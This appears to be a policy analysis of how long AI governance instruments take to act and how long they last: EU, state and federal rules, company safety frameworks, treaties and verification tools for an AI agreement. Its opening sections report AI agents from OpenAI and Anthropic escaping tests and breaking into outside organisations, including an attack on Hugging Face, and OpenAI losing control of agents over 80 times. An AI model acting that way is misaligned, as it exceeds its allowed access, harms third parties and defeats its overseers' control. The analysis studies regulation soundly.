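The first hard test of the Act concerns AI agents that broke into outside organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. The EU is investigating both companies, but *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the companies in late November. More than five years after the Act was proposed, it is still unclear whether it covers such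 incidents.

### State laws in California and New York

American states have moved much faster. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used.

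Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in January 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, just under 12 months after Wiener introduced it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months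 after its introduction.

The amendments weakened the law somewhat. They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The law still creates an office in the state's financial regulator, which can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some of the details will therefore come even later.

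A state can act sooner if it already has a law that fits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, four months after the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites at its head California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both decades older than SB 53.

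Filing the lawsuit took four months, and a court could take years to order anything. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Still, the suit may already be having some effect, because it made public OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

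### Federal rules

Most US federal regulation comes from agencies rather than directly from Congress. An agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, revises it and issues a final version. In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, traced 16 rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 the GAO looked at the 58 significant safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. Those took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

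A few very slow rules can pull an average well above the median, so a typical rule probably took somewhat less time than the GAO's averages suggest. Workplace safety is also an unusually slow field, both because the agency has to show that each standard is feasible for the industries it covers and because the courts examine its evidence closely.

Agencies often skip the slowest steps of rulemaking. The GAO estimated that between 2003 and 2010 they issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal for comment. The most important example for AI is export controls, which Congress has exempted from the usual procedure.

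In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that freedom to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could often rent time on them in another country. BIS filed its rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres now need a licence for the chips if they supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The public has 60 days to comment on the rule, although it is already in force. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence.

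The three days don't include the roughly four years that the gap stayed open after the United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in October 2022. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule "long-awaited". The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. An executive rule is very fast once the people in charge want it, but persuading them can take as long as passing a law.

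| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Rules apply | Months from proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | 22 |
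| US rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | Less than 1 |

### New agencies

A government can set up an expert body quickly if the body has no legal powers. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute published its first test results on leading models in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. It needed no new law, but it depended on the companies' cooperation because it could not force them to hand over a model.

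The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute had a director by February 2024 and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by August. In November 2024, a year after the announcement, it published a joint evaluation with its British counterpart.

The EU's AI Office has taken longer because it is a regulator. The Commission established it on 24 January 2024, before Parliament held its final vote on the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The office then waited 30 months for its enforcement powers. It did useful work in the meantime, including hiring staff and overseeing a code of practice for general-purpose models. A funder who supports expertise inside such an office can therefore expect some benefit well before the office issues its first fine.

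### Company commitments

Company commitments spread faster than laws. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and having a deadline helped. By March 2025, about 18 months after the first framework, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

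Anthropic did not switch on the stronger safeguards in its framework until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, 20 months after publishing the framework. The delay was partly by design, since the safeguards were meant for models more capable than those of 2023. Still, if the measure is a change in how a company handles its models, a company commitment can take about as long as a state law.

The companies' promises have not lasted long. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026, 29 months later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, 16 months after the first version, to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2023, OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing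 power to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team ten months later.

Each of the framework changes follows the same logic. A company that stops alone falls behind competitors that continue, so its promise to stop becomes harder to keep just as it starts to matter. This is a serious weakness for anyone with short timelines, because commercial pressure will be greatest just before transformative AI arrives.

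Laws can make some of these promises binding. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a framework, and California's requirement took effect 27 months after Anthropic began doing this voluntarily. However, SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company, which can rewrite it as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments less than two months after the law took effect.

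The lawsuit against OpenAI is an attempt to make promises binding in another way. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public with its assurances about monitoring and secure testing. If a court agrees, companies that ignore their public safety promises will face legal risk. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or make vaguer ones.

### How long measures last

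Measures that can be adopted quickly are often less durable. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies generally had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster point out that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

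Another export rule, published on 30 September 2025, lasted an even shorter time, about six weeks. It extended restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). Because BIS postponed the rule without repealing it, the government could bring it back with little notice, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

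BIS also softened its policy on selling chips directly to China. For about three years, its default had been to refuse licences for advanced AI chips. On 15 January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The change took effect the day it was published.

But other chip controls have survived. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch in another country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The broader policy of restricting China's access to chips has lasted through two administrations. Individual rules change much faster than the policy they serve,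 so building lasting support for a policy may be worth more than working on the wording of one rule.

The British and American AI safety institutes have both continued under new names and with new priorities. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, 15 months after its launch, and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, 19 months after its launch. Neither government disbanded its institute's technical staff, who would be hard to replace. The American institute has also lasted longer than Biden's executive order on AI, which was in force for less than 15 months.

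State AI laws are under threat from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. A bipartisan draft House bill from June 2026 would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

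Replacing the state laws with a federal one could make regulation stronger. A draft by Senate negotiators would also override the state laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These provisions go much further than SB 53. A safety group criticized the House draft for doing too little about advanced AI.

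The most important question is whether a rule will be in force when it is needed. In an invented example, an executive rule takes effect at once, but each year there is a one in three chance that the government withdraws it. A law takes two years to come into effect and then has a 5% chance of repeal each year. If transformative AI arrives after 18 months, the executive rule has a 54% chance of being in force and the law has no chance. If it arrives after three years, the chances are 30% for the rule and 95% for the law. A forecast of three years is therefore not enough to justify preferring the faster instrument.

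### Typical lags and the missing failures

| Instrument | Time to first effect | Durability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, applied to a new incident | 4 months to a lawsuit, longer to a ruling | The older law stays in place |
| Executive order or export rule | Days after signing or filing, often after years of argument | Six weeks to more than three years |
| Ordinary US federal rule | About 4 years on average in the GAO's 16 cases, range 1 to 14 | Usually takes a new rulemaking, a court or Congress to undo |
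| State AI law | 12 to 22 months from introduction | New York weakened its law before it took effect, and Congress may override both |
| EU law | About 1 year for a narrow ban, 4 to 7 years for the main parts of the AI Act | Main duties survive, but the EU delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months |
| Expert institute without legal powers | 12 to 13 months to first published tests | Both still exist, with new names and narrower aims |
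| Regulator with legal powers | 31 months from creation to first formal requests | Too early to tell |
| Company safety framework | Immediate on paper, 20 months to Anthropic's first stronger safeguards | Anthropic dropped its pause commitments after 29 months |

Most rows rest on one or two cases, so they are better as rough guides than as forecasts. They also leave out most failures, because a bill that never passes has no date of adoption. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. In recent Congresses, only a few percent of bills have become law. The GAO's averages also leave out failures, because both samples include only rules that agencies finished.

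Someone planning a campaign for a new law should therefore multiply the survival probability by the chance that the law passes. Under the short distribution, where the two-year survival probability S(2) is 0.50, a bill with a 10% chance of passing and a two-year lag keeps 5% of its value.

Failed bills can also distort estimates of the lag, as in California. SB 53 took 12 months, which would preserve 81% of its value under the short distribution. But the campaign began with SB 1047, and 23 months passed between that bill's introduction and the day SB 53 took effect, which would preserve about 52%. Counting SB 1047 as a plain failure would also be wrong, because its supporters already had a sponsor, allies and a clear idea of the governor's objections when they tried again.

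The durability column probably overstates how durable the newest measures are. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for only 11 months, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. Neither has been through a change of governor or a federal law designed to replace it.

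## How long treaties and international bodies take

A law in one country does not restrain AI companies in another, and governments often hesitate to restrict their own companies for fear of falling behind. A treaty could solve both problems, but several governments have to agree on it, and each then has to get it approved at home.

### The stages of a treaty

Governments first have to take a subject seriously enough to start talks. Their diplomats then negotiate a text, and leaders or ministers sign it. A signature usually signals only an intention to join. Ratification binds a country and often requires a vote in parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The treaty enters into force once enough countries have ratified it. If it provides for inspections, someone still has to hire the inspectors and agree with each country on what they may see.

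Negotiators decide how many countries must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, but 44 named countries must ratify it first. Several have not, so it is still not in force thirty years later. A 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents needed only three ratifications.

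Leaders can skip ratification by making a political agreement, which can take effect as soon as they announce it, but their successors can drop it just as easily.

### What slows negotiations down

Negotiating times vary widely, even for agreements on the same subject. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days to negotiate a trade agreement in 1998, whereas the Doha Round of world trade talks had no end in sight after ten years. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions.

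Permanent agreements also take longer to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that bargaining lasted twice as long when the agreement had no end date. This is likely because governments hold out for better terms if they expect to live with them indefinitely. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) studied 168 agreements and found that how long talks lasted also depended on whether a government or an outside organisation made the first proposal.

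Among 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, countries that helped negotiate a treaty were more likely to sign it, but not necessarily more likely to ratify it.

On this evidence, the quickest AI treaty would be a temporary one between two countries. That is only a rough guide, because none of these studies focuses on rivals limiting a technology that both think could decide a war.

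### Fast treaties and slow ones

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is one of the fastest treaties on record. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That summer, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took four weeks to draft a convention that obliges countries to report such accidents. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

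Besides the shock of Chernobyl, it helped that the IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in January 1985. The convention also requires little of governments, which only have to pass on information after an accident. Countries took much longer to agree on reactor safety. The Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl, and relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

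The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect quickly even though it imposed real costs. Talks on it began in December 1986, governments adopted it in September 1987, and the first limits applied from July 1989. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. However, chemists had published the original warning in 1974, and an earlier ozone convention, from 1985, contained no limits.

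The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later and returned in March 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years to negotiate, but its successor, New START, took less than one. By then the two countries had been inspecting each other under START I for nearly 15 years, and negotiators could reuse much of the system.

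Nuclear inspections began much more slowly. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957, but it did not inspect anything until the early 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was signed about three years after the first American draft of August 1965. It entered into force in March 1970, and Finland signed the first inspection agreement under it in February 1972. For the next two decades, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA approved a stronger model for inspections in 1997.

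The Chemical Weapons Convention took even longer. A working group in Geneva took it up in 1980, and it opened for signature in January 1993. About 40 countries had to reach consensus, and they needed a way to let inspectors into private chemical plants without exposing trade secrets. The convention then needed 65 ratifications, which delayed its entry into force until April 1997. A preparatory commission used the wait to recruit and train inspectors, so inspections began by June.

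| Treaty | Start | Signature | First effect | Years | Chance of finishing in time: short, middle, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention | April 1986 | September 1986 | Duty to report, October 1986 | 0.5 | 96%, 99%, over 99% |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | Inspections, April 2011 | 1.9 | 52%, 83%, 95% |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | First limits, July 1989 | 2.6 | 37%, 75%, 92% |
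| NPT | August 1965 | July 1968 | First inspection agreement, February 1972 | 6.5 | 7%, 40%, 71% |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | Inspections, July 1988 | 6.6 | 7%, 39%, 71% |
| IAEA statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | Inspections, early 1960s | About 8 | 4%, 32%, 64% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | Inspections, June 1997 | 17 | Under 1%, 11%, 38% |

The last column applies the three reference distributions to a treaty that starts now and takes as long as the one listed. It overstates a new treaty's chances, because governments succeeded in concluding all seven treaties in the table. In the short case, a treaty with inspections has a reasonable chance only if governments conclude it as quickly as New START, whose negotiators could build on START I. AI has no comparable earlier treaty.

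### Whether treaties work

A treaty can enter into force without having any effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review they carried out with colleagues. The review covered 224 quantitative studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm.

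Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no detectable difference. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement as something to compare, so the researchers chose the comparison before they saw the pattern.

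This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes that a transparency treaty would be enough for AI, but the headline is stronger than the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either failed or lacked rigorous study, and a treaty that hasn't been rigorously studied may still have worked. The average also includes successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. The review covered only treaties between more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty, under which the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. An agreement between the United States and China would also fall outside its scope.

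Treaties' effects are also hard to measure because countries choose which treaties to join. If those that sign already planned to comply, a study may credit the treaty with changes that would have happened anyway. Repressive governments may also sign human rights treaties to look respectable, which would make the treaties seem harmful. Political scientists were arguing about this long before the 2022 review. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) acknowledges this problem but argues that a treaty can both attract willing countries and constrain them.

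Studies in the review found larger effects around signature than after ratification or entry into force. One of its authors suggested to Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that the attention and contact during negotiations might matter more than enforcement years later. If so, treaties start to work earlier than the table suggests. The early effect could also arise because governments signed when they were about to change course anyway. And goodwill among diplomats is a weak safeguard when a country could gain a large advantage by secretly training a more powerful model.

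### International bodies for AI

The UN took 17 months to set up an expert panel on AI. In September 2024 its members agreed to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can make rules. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

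Governments set up the network of AI safety institutes faster. They announced it in Seoul in May 2024, and its members, nine countries and the EU, first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. It can help countries agree on how to test AI, but China is not a member and the network has no power over companies.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, took nearly two and a half years from the first negotiating meeting in April 2022 to signature in September 2024. It does not cover national defence.

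Talks between the United States and China matter more for the most advanced AI, because companies in those two countries build nearly all the leading models. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

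The incident channel closely resembles the nuclear accident convention, since both cost little and need no inspectors. But the convention specifies which accidents a country must report and to whom. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

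Limits on AI development look much further away. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which later negotiators could build on.

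### What verifying an AI agreement would take

Rival governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI unless each can check what the other is doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that a country declares and finding the computing that it hides. For declared computing, inspectors need to confirm that the country trained and used its models as it claims, and that the models meet the agreed rules. To find hidden computing, they need to account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure that there are no secret ones. Iraq's weapons programme shows why checking only what a country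 declares is not enough.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff need little new technology, but a loyal workforce could keep a secret from all three. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

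The country under inspection will not want to hand over its models and data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one possible solution. As the chips work, they produce cryptographic commitments, a kind of digital fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. The country later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the fingerprints show whether it has brought the real data. Software inspected by both sides then checks whether the work followed the rules, and the other side sees only the result.

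The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a way to run jointly inspected code on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

An agreement might also have to restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and Scher warns that others may turn out to be undesirable.

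### How long the verification tools will take

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compared what governments could verify at the time with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Its rating for rules on computing in data centres rose from "no" to "yes", while its rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited". The November agreement on military decisions therefore covers one of the areas where verification has the worst prospects.

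More detailed estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately, if countries allow access |
| Software that recognises AI work from power use or data traffic | Under 2 years, plus months to years to mass-produce the sensors |
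| Secure processors added to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including time for them to spread |
| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |

These estimates are informed guesses, and they count time only from when people start working seriously on the tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most were still in research and development. In August 2026, tomsmilton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on AI verification full-time and that total spending so far was under £15 million. tomsmilton runs Amodo, which builds such tools, and so has an interest in making the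 field sound neglected. Even if the true number of engineers were four times as high, it would be a tenth of the roughly 600 technical safety staff in McAleese's 2025 count.

Some practical work on verification has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that reruns AI work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its verification equipment. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

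It is debatable how much the missing tools are holding up a treaty. The history of nuclear testing suggests they can matter a great deal. Talks on banning all tests began in 1958 and stalled over how to check for underground explosions. In July 1963, negotiators left underground tests out and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The INF Treaty suggests that tools are not always the obstacle. Its inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, which was possible long before the treaty was signed in 1987, but Soviet leaders had refused to let inspectors in.

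Both problems seem to apply to AI. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so countries that badly wanted an agreement could start with inspectors. Better tools would let them agree while revealing less, which should make a treaty easier to accept, but the tools will not persuade a president who opposes international rules.

Building the tools while negotiating the treaty also improves the chance of finishing in time. Suppose the tools take three years to build and a treaty takes three years to negotiate and ratify. If governments wait for the tools before they start talking, the process takes six years and has an 8% chance of finishing in time under the short distribution, or 43% under the middle one. If both start now, the process takes three years and the chances are 31% and 70%. Engineers who start early risk building tools for a treaty that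 never comes, but Scher and Thiergart note that many of the tools could also help governments enforce their own laws.

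## Governance work prepared for short notice

People can do most of the work behind a law or treaty before any government is willing to adopt it. They can draft the text, hire and train enforcement staff, give an agency the legal authority it will need, and set up ways to collect information from companies. This work is slow, but a government with all this in place can act quickly once an accident or an election changes what politicians will accept. The drafters of the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, for example, already had voluntary guidelines to work from. MIRI's proposed "off switch", the means to halt AI development if governments decide to, would be similar preparation.

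Suppose a law requiring outside tests of advanced models normally takes four years from first draft to first test. Advocates who prepare might spend three years on drafting, hiring and persuasion, then need three months once politicians want the law. If politicians want it three and a half years from now, advocates who prepared would see the first tests after 3.75 years, while those who started only then would see them after 7.5 years. The table gives the chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

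| Distribution | Prepared in advance (3.75 years) | Started at the occasion (7.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 22% | 5% |
| Middle | 61% | 34% |
| Broad | 85% | 67% |

These figures assume that the occasion comes. If the chance of that is only 50%, they all halve. Preparation that starts now and takes three years would miss an occasion in 2027, and would be wasted if transformative AI came before any occasion. The two dates are probably linked, because frightening incidents are more likely when AI is improving fast. A crisis may therefore leave only months to act, in which case only work that is already finished can help.

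### How crises turn into laws

In a 1984 book on health and transport policy in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change usually needs a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. He used the term "policy windows" for the brief periods when all three coincide. Advocates rarely have time to write a good proposal once a window opens, so they keep one ready and attach it to whatever problem comes up.

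The American drug law of 1962 came about in much this way. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, but by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. In July, newspapers reported that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. After more than two and a half years of preparation, a stronger bill became law about three months later, when President Kennedy signed it in October. The law fitted the crisis only loosely, since its best-known rule made companies prove that their drugs worked, while the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous.

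Many crises produce no law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Four months later, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed, although most voters supported it. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters changed policy more where organised experts were ready to make use of them. Even so, stories like Kefauver's make preparation look better than it is, because few people write about bills prepared for a crisis that never came.

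### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding how to use it. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it, and that its military uses make some government oversight necessary. They also think it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. On these assumptions, a government that waits until the risks are obvious will regulate badly or too late.

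Winter and Bullock's list starts with information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule but never finished it. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They would add outside audits later, and protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

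Another proposal is for Congress to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and fund it properly. Its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much money. The government would also hire more experts than it currently needs, perhaps with a "reserve corps" from industry that it could call up in an emergency, and set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing models.

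For now, Winter and Bullock would not ban AI research or make companies prove a system is safe before building it. They argue that governments have been very bad at predicting technology, and that early rules are hard to undo. They also oppose wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. They think Congress should not override state AI laws until it has a federal replacement, since it might never pass one. Only 27 of the bills it passed in 2023 became law.

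Some of their proposals would further shorten the part of the work that must be done quickly. For instance, legislators can debate and pass an "if-then" rule in advance that applies only when a stated condition is met, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Nobody then has to win a vote during a crisis.

Flexible definitions are meant to keep prepared rules from going out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Less than five months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such thresholds, because it can update them without a new law.

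This approach suits someone who is very unsure about timelines, because most of it helps whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2045. But the slow part also depends on Congress, which has to pass the whistleblower bill and fund the testing centre, and Winter and Bullock concede that bills to create a federal testing regime have had no serious chance. Under the short distribution, half the probability falls within the next two years, so capacity that takes several years to build would usually come too late. Hiring and voluntary security standards are better options in that case, because agencies can start on them with their existing powers.

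A government with more power to regulate might also use it too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that collecting information and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Their reply is fair for most of the measures they list, but less convincing for if-then rules, which could impose heavy restrictions if legislators choose the wrong condition.

Winter and Bullock's claims about what is politically possible have held up less well. In April 2026 they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. In November, American voters approved dozens of local measures to restrict data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US expansion. These limits are mostly local, and Winter and Bullock probably had a national ban in mind.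 But if opinion can move this far in seven months, it makes sense to prepare some measures that look impossible today.

### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in September 2025 that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%. He still thinks most regulation is premature. He argued in the interview that democratic governments are supposed to react to what citizens want, and that nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to govern it.

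Ball worries most about path dependency, where early choices limit later ones. For example, rules designed to stop AI from escaping human control might hold back open-source models, which could turn out to be the best protection against a few companies becoming too powerful. He also expects industries to capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs. He asks why governments should extend old institutions when advanced AI may make better ones possible.

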